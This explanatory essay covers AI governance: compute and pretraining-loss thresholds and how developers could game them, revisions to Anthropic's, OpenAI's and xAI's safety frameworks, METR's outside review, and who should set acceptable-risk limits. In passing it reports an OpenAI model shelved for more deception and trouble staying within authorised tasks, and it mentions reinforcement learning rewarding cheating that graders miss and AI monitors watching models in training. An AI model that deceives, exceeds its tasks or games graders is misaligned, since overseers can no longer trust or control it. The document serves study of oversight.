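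Developers could also exploit the choice of what to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. Scaling laws describe that run, and later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, or 14% in the largest case they knew. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, which makes a running total impractical. But they also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. The EU and California count the later training too. This helps when the later training is large, as it can be with reinforcement learning, but a technique that adds only 1% to the total is unlikely to push a model over the threshold, even if it makes the model much more capable.

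The number format also affects the compute total. Chips can do arithmetic with fewer digits, which is faster but less precise. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips run about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and that the newer Rubin generation runs 4.4 times as many. SB 53 counts integer or floating-point operations without specifying their precision, so the same chips running for the same time can produce totals that differ by these factors. A developer could report a smaller total by choosing the slower format, but this risk is theoretical because the developer would give up a lot of speed. Commercial pressure is towards the faster format, which makes the reported total larger.

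Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁵. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but it is well below California's threshold, and EU guidance does not count the large model's training toward the small model's total. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's 2026 models came partly from a similar process, but this is only a guess based on published loss figures.

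If the same company trains both models, the large one still brings the company under the law. The gap is wider when a second company trains a small model on answers bought or copied from the first. The second company could end up with a capable model without ever running a large training job, so neither the compute threshold nor a check of its cloud bills would reveal much.

Heim and Koessler argued that developers who cut computation to evade a threshold will get a weaker model if their method stays the same. Distillation and better training methods both weaken this argument, and methods are now changing quickly.

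### A limit on how well a model predicts

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number, the pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two tokens.

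In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from this training, so developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, even though they show competitors where the company stands. He expects more transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be.

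He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Because these limits would restrict development, they would be far more demanding than the coverage tests in American and European law.

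A limit on loss would solve part of the drift problem. If a developer finds a better pretraining method, a FLOP count doesn't reflect the improvement, but the loss falls and the model reaches the limit sooner. The drawback is that a developer can add up its planned computation in advance but can't know the loss for certain until there is a model to test.

Different companies' losses are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters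 instead would remove this difference if both companies used the same test text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own code, which other companies can't use for a comparison.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures because he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would also need other measures. Loss describes a model only at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

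This omission could push companies towards riskier training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's position that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For instance, it can reward cheating that graders miss. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

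Some evidence supports the first of these worries. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated the two models the same.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then build smarter ones despite a limit on pre-training perplexity.

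They also show how a company could game a limit on loss by making its model look worse than it is. Suppose it built a model that never used the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but others would be subtler. A company might train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to reverse, change how it splits text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at a time instead of one. It might have ordinary technical reasons for some of these choices, so even an honest auditor could struggle to decide whether it had cheated. All of this is hypothetical, since no limit on loss exists.

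Compute totals are harder to manipulate in this way because cloud companies and hardware records can confirm them. The main weakness of compute thresholds is that they go out of date.

A limit on loss could also let unused knowledge accumulate if developers keep improving their methods without applying them to new models. Somebody could leak or steal that knowledge, and a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict progress in pretraining methods as well. They support Pachocki's idea even without that restriction, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and because they expect others to notice flagrant gaming and tighten the standard. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge whether companies had stayed within the limit, but Pachocki did not propose one.

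## What happens when companies set and judge their own thresholds?

Companies have weakened some of their published safety rules and strengthened others, and only part of the weakening looks like a race to the bottom. A company may also weaken a rule because it has learned that the rule works badly, or because it was about to break the rule. A race is the most likely explanation when the company cites its rivals' behaviour as the reason, or when a rival has just weakened a similar rule.

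### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so anyone can compare them. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic said it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some kinds of answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from users, or delete the model's parameters if it couldn't protect them from theft. It would also pause training of any model of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough.

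Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general promise. The table lists the main differences, most of which GovAI identified when it compared the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping work | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Promise to delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
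| Security against theft by governments | Required at the highest thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A threshold that required a written safety case | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, but no threshold | Not covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered, along with chemical and biological ones | Not covered |
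| Sabotage by AI systems | No threshold | A new threshold |
| Public reporting | Key findings on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic said it made the rewrite partly because the thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the trial ended. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can't easily persuade governments or rivals to act.

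Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND's conclusion that stopping the most capable government hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Unlike these two reasons, Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise to stop involves competition, since it feared that careless rivals would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. A race to the bottom can start when a company reacts in this way to what it expects rivals to do.

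The promise also had exceptions from the start, and they became broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, most of the stronger safeguards applied only if rivals adopted them too or Anthropic had a clear lead. Each version gave more weight to rivals' behaviour, and this trend is better evidence of competitive pressure than any single edit.

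Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it was already using. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which it had activated in May 2025, whatever its rivals did. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's comparison, had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. OpenAI did not do so in the next big test, less than six months later, when it paused work on Astra.

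Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from its policy is harder to interpret. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, but in it Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models and publish important results while it worked out what the threshold should be. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the subject without settling that question. Anthropic gave no explanation in the new policy, and GovAI guessed that the company no longer expected such attacks to reach a catastrophic scale. Competition is an unlikely motive, since a company gains little by removing a category that triggered no safeguards. Anthropic also kept acting on the danger, holding back its newest model in November 2026 to strengthen protections against hacking.

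Another change came at a more awkward time. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but said this was getting harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. The public may have lost little, because Anthropic had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models. But outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company removes a threshold that its models are about to reach, even if the replacement is better.

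### Smaller edits in both directions

Anthropic had loosened a rule before. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard that ASL-3 required. Until then, the only insiders the company didn't have to guard against were highly skilled ones working for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to a model's parameters or the right to request it. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so theft by one of the few employees capable of it would change the risk very little. That may be right, but the company made the argument just as it had to meet the standard.

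In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It disclosed this and several other lapses, and extended the interval between tests to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. A regulator might have made the same change, but it would not have been the party that missed the deadline.

Sometimes a careful reader can't tell whether an edit loosens a rule. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could significantly help a team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has also covered weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, which makes it stricter, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which makes it looser. A model that gave partial help with a weapon ten times as deadly as COVID-19 might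 have met only the old definition, while one that fully replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet only the new one.

Other edits strengthened outside scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete reports and set a minimum of 200 employees instead, but it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic explained these smaller edits in terms of practicality, secrecy and accuracy, and didn't mention rivals.

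### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards after a careless release by a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

One of its conditions, that OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival, rules out the worst outcome, in which two companies take turns undercutting each other. But the weakest developer can still lead others to lower their standards. Suppose OpenAI normally required safeguards that block 95% of harmful requests, and a rival released an equally dangerous model that blocks 50%. If OpenAI judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it could lower its requirement to 60% and still be stricter than its rival.

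That judgement depends on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what other available models already make possible. Suppose one dangerous model on the market leads to $1 billion of harm a year, and each further model adds only $100 million because criminals already have the first. With five such models, the yearly harm is $1.4 billion. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would prevent only $100 million of harm a year, since criminals would switch to another, but if all five had held back, there would have been no harm.

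If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These steps make the argument visible, but they don't limit how often the company can use it.

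Anterola and colleagues quote a similar statement from Google DeepMind, that the measures in its own framework will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is true of many AI risks, since a criminal can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The statement would be evidence of a race if Google DeepMind used it to justify weaker protection, but it is equally a reason to want common rules. OpenAI's clause is also weak evidence of a race on its own. It lets the company respond to a careless rival, but when OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it justified the decision by the strength of its own safeguards.

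Anthropic has also promised to strengthen its safeguards in response to competitors. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it does. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay its models to do so. These promises could lead companies to raise each other's safety standards, but the first is fragile. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so doubt about a single one frees Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge this.

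### How outsiders score the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

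The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which average to 34%, the highest overall score. The table shows five of the companies, and its last row shows the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best policy on every criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
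| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Low scores are not surprising, because the benchmark is demanding and AI is a young industry. The last row reflects worse on the companies because it shows that most could triple their scores by adopting promises a competitor has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where improvement needs no new science. Seven of the 12 policies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

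Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises without clearly explaining why. The most striking example is xAI, the developer of Grok, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a document describing its test results, which it had promised to share. These facts are better explained by a company avoiding its own rule than by a race with competitors, because none of them involves a rival's move.

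Six companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, received no score because they had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. Any average score for the published policies therefore makes the industry look better than it is.

One limit of these scores is that they measure whether a promise exists, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch anything dangerous. Another is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind in these scores, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

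Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2. Version 3.0 would probably lose points for lacking a promise to pause and gain some for its risk reports. But a company that insincerely promises to pause scores higher than one that admits it wouldn't. The scores are best understood as measuring how firmly outsiders could hold a company to its commitments, and the typical company, at 18%, has kept a lot of discretion.

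### When a threshold costs a company something

Companies do not always loosen a rule once it becomes expensive. OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model when it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

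OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the cost is ongoing, because other AI systems now monitor the company's models during much of their training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

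OpenAI tightened security partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and it would probably have done so even if Astra had been well below the Critical level. The clearest effects of the threshold are the extra restrictions on Astra itself, such as monitoring every use of the model with tools. These restrictions delayed the release but did not prevent it.

OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model,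 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is stronger evidence than the first delay, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market after its own tests, without an incident forcing it to. The standard was not one of the framework's six capability thresholds, because it concerned how the model behaved rather than what it could do. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed.

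Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers for ASL-3. These programs detect and block dangerous questions and answers. The company says some other companies have since adopted similar defences against biological weapons. Anthropic had to spend money on its own safeguards before it knew whether its models needed them.

These cases show that company thresholds have some effect. They don't rule out bias, because outsiders hear about the models that a company decided to stop and rarely about those it could have stopped but didn't. The companies involved also scored highest in the outside comparison, so their conduct is little evidence of how a developer with a vague framework or none would behave.

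### Who decides when a company has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's old policy gave the executives who make the final decision a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, as GovAI noted. Such a declaration could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can therefore make a company's judgments about its own models less reliable.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to judge. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it changed the wording again to cover cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If a shortage of computing power halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled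 it again, the overall rate would be unchanged, and the company would not have crossed the threshold under the new wording. Anthropic says the threshold should identify the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered this threshold. The non-profit METR reviewed the report and concluded in November that the company had understated how much its progress had accelerated.

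METR had also examined the question directly, using internal company data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

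Four days later, Anthropic judged that its newest released model was below the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, counting expected progress.

METR's doubling is close to Anthropic's threshold but measures something different. Anthropic compares the progress of AI capabilities as a whole with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR measured well-specified tasks, and its comparison period ran until October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. Anthropic could have accepted METR's figure and still argued that it had not crossed the threshold, but it chose the cautious reading, at least for the company as a whole.

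METR disagreed with the August report on a matter that triggers safeguards, and it could do so only because it had seen internal data. Without that access, the public would have had only the company's account until the next risk report, three to six months later. The order of events doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

Admitting that the threshold had been crossed also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier. Under the current policy, outsiders must then review any risk report with significant redactions, and the company should pursue ambitious goals for security, record-keeping and tests of its models' behaviour. The policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Investors may even welcome the news that a company's research is moving twice as fast. They would have no such reason to welcome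 a model crossing a biological weapons threshold, so Anthropic's openness here is not a reliable guide to how it would judge that one.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it speeds up research would be valuable to its rivals, and publishing them might worsen the race that the policy is meant to prevent. But the redactions are a harder problem because the company under review chose what the public could see. Its policy partly addresses this by asking outside reviewers to say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. METR's comment on the redactions told readers how much was missing, which is more than they would have learned from the redacted text alone.

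### What an outside body can check

Anyone with two versions of a framework can check whether the wording has changed. Stelling and colleagues could do little more than this, and they say that judging the quality of a company's process would require internal documents and test data. The next table separates checks that need only the framework's text from those that need internal evidence.

| Question | From published documents | With access to records, staff and models |
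|---|---|---|
| Has the company weakened a rule? | Often, if it keeps old versions and explains changes | Yes, and perhaps the real reasons too |
| Did it run the tests it promised? | Only what it chooses to report | Yes |
| Has a model crossed a threshold written in words? | Rarely | Outsiders can repeat the tests but still have to interpret words like "many" |
| Do the safeguards work? | Only the company's own scores | Yes, by trying to get past them |
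| Is the company right about expected progress? | No | Partly now, and fully only when the progress does or doesn't arrive |

METR had this kind of access because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers for its risk reports, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. The EU's AI Office doesn't need a company's agreement, because the Commission can now demand documents and test models itself. Officials can also read evidence without publishing it, so fear of helping rivals is a weaker reason to withhold it from officials than from the public. For the AI research threshold, officials could ask for the material behind METR's redacted passages.

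The usefulness of these powers depends on having enough staff to exercise them. Anthropic publishes two to four risk reports a year and gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on each. Suppose ten developers did the same and the AI Office reviewed every report. It would have 20 to 40 reviews a year. If each took 30 days, an average of about 1.6 to 3.3 would be under way at any time. If each also needed four people, as the scoring of the frameworks did, the reviews would occupy 7 to 13 specialists, not counting any staff needed to test models.

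Testing would take more staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about three new models a month will cross the EU's compute threshold until the end of 2028. If one team needed a month to test each model, the office would need at least three teams working continuously, each with people who understand cyberattacks, biology and AI research. It could save effort by concentrating on the few most capable models, but someone would first have to identify them.

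Slow review is as much of a problem as the numbers. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. A reviewer who started on the day of the announcement and took Anthropic's 30 days would have finished three days after the release. Anthropic's own reviewers may also be too late, since they may receive a report up to a week after the board does and comment after the company has made its decision. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier and may require this later.

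## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

A reviewer with full access to a company's tests could say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the tests can't show whether the threshold is set at the right level. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. People might still disagree about whether to accept that risk because the model would also speed up medical research, and further tests of the model wouldn't settle the disagreement.

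*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then later estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the estimate with the criteria. Estimating the harm is a technical matter, but setting the criteria means judging how much danger some people may impose on others.

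The economists' case for delegation depends on the company knowing more than the regulator, and that knowledge mostly helps the company estimate the risk. OpenAI probably knows better than any government office how often Astra can break into a browser, but that doesn't make it a better judge of how much risk the browser's users should bear. The economic example avoided this problem by defining the right cutoff as the one a fully informed regulator would choose.

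Whether a risk is worth accepting is a value question, and the answer depends partly on what the risk would cost to reduce. Companies know what their safeguards cost and can give that information to whoever decides. But companies lack some of the facts needed to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

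### The case for governments

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds and have better incentives than companies. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never used it and had no say in its release.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, reached the same conclusion about offshore oil. Take a made-up accident that would cost $10 billion, of which the operator would pay $1 billion. A safety measure costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000. It saves society $10 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But it saves the operator only $1 million, so an operator that sets its own limit has a reason to set one that doesn't require the measure.

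Norway, a wealthy country with an experienced regulator, nevertheless requires offshore operators to set their own criteria for major accidents, on the principle that whoever runs an installation is fully responsible for its hazards. The regulator, Havtil, has since commissioned several reports on the alternatives. Its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* summarises one that compares four approaches, from leaving most of the choice to industry to adding regulatory requirements, and finds advantages and disadvantages in each.

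Koessler and colleagues also want the limit written down before anyone estimates the risk. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether a company is much stricter about one danger than another.

They concede that the value judgements are hard because somebody has to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. But companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, refers to "severe" harm without defining it. Stelling and colleagues scored the company 4% on setting a risk tolerance.

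Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, take a similar view. They want government regulators to set the levels of harm that society will accept and developers to show that their models stay below them. They say setting these levels can't be left to industry alone because tolerance for risk varies between sectors and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one.

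Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but they leave open the hardest part, which is choosing the numbers. One of their examples is a model that speeds up AI research by *y*% and makes a loss of control *z*% more likely, but they give no values for *y* or *z*.

Koessler and colleagues would still have companies base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are so uncertain. Companies would start defining risk thresholds straight away, and regulators would eventually take over. Their argument about legitimacy therefore concerns who should eventually set the limit on harm, and it is compatible with companies setting the test scores.

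### What surveyed experts think

To support their case, Raman and colleagues say that 51 to 78% of surveyed experts agreed that third parties need to set such thresholds, but the survey did not include that question.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts how far they agreed that each of 27 safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. One measure was to monitor models against "redline risk or capability thresholds set by a third-party", such as a regulator or standards body, and to prepare to halt development and release immediately after a breach. Agreement that this measure would be effective ranged from 51% to 78% across the four risks.

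An expert who thought halting dangerous models would work could agree with this statement without caring who set the threshold. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes the main practical objections. They warn that agreeing with a measure doesn't necessarily mean an expert wants governments to adopt it.

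The sample was small and unbalanced. Of 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey. Four in five respondents worked in universities or non-profits, and only six worked in industry.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked who should set thresholds. They invited 379 experts from the OECD's AI network and leading research institutions, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Just over a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector. About 127 people rated each statement on this question from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

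| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

These experts clearly rejected leaving the choice to companies, but they also didn't want governments to decide alone. They were neutral on an arrangement much like the limited delegation that does best in the economic models. Their support for panels is harder to interpret, because members of a panel that includes everyone can still disagree, and the statement didn't include a rule for who would then decide.

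The respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44). They also agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They averaged 0 on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be kept off the market. So experts who distrusted companies' judgement also doubted that anyone could yet apply a strict limit on harm.

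### How other regulators chose their numbers

Aviation regulators had a long accident record to work from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in every million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could bring it down, and divided the allowance equally among them:

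1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The one-in-a-billion limit rests partly on evidence, partly on convention, and partly on a value judgement that the existing accident rate was an acceptable starting point for new aircraft.

American nuclear regulators had very few reactor accidents to count, so they started from risks that people already faced. In 1983 they proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had a roughly 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit came to about 5 in 10 million. The regulators also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. To check a reactor against the limit, engineers combined the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which they could measure.

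Koessler and colleagues found that most other regulators had reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. Shipping regulators decided how much benefit should justify a death by looking at aviation, because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because a scientific advance might be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

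British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, many British rules require an operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This uses the company's knowledge of costs without letting the company choose the limits. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported a similar middle band for AI (0.90).

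Regulators also disagree with one another. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed the rules for sites with major hazards in seven EU countries and found significant differences. Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents at all. A government's right to choose a number therefore doesn't imply that there is one correct number.

### Three replies

The strongest objection to a government limit on AI risk is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply it. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now. Companies could also exploit the uncertainty by producing low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. For a biological weapon, the stages might run from the idea to acquiring materials to releasing the weapon. But errors in the same direction multiply, so if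 five assessors each estimate half the true probability of their stage, the final estimate is 32 times too low.

Poor estimates matter less if the limit is far from the plausible range. Suppose experts can only say that a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. They can't tell whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it clearly fails a limit of 1 in 10 billion. A very strict limit would be easy to apply, but it might stop every frontier model.

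Another objection is that AI has almost no accident record. Experts discussed this at the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, according to the OECD's account. Some stressed that frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses, so little can be learned about them from past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

That reply is only partly convincing, because nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe. Experience will also accumulate slowly. If five companies operate for ten years under a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each per year, and the true risk from each is ten times higher, the chance that a disaster reveals the mistake in that time is only about 5%. Regulators would have to learn from smaller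 incidents and near misses, which is a good reason to make companies report them.

Governments also have their own interests in AI. France and Germany asked the European Commission to raise its compute threshold partly to ease the burden on their own companies. A government that fears falling behind another country may want looser limits, just as a company that fears falling behind its rivals may. It may also want powerful models for its armed forces.

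This weakens the claim that regulators have better incentives, but it doesn't help the companies' case much, since companies also have commercial interests and the public can't vote them out. It suggests that a government should publish its limit and the reasoning behind it. It would also help to consult people outside government and industry, as American nuclear regulators did on their safety goals.

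### What a limit on 1,000 deaths means

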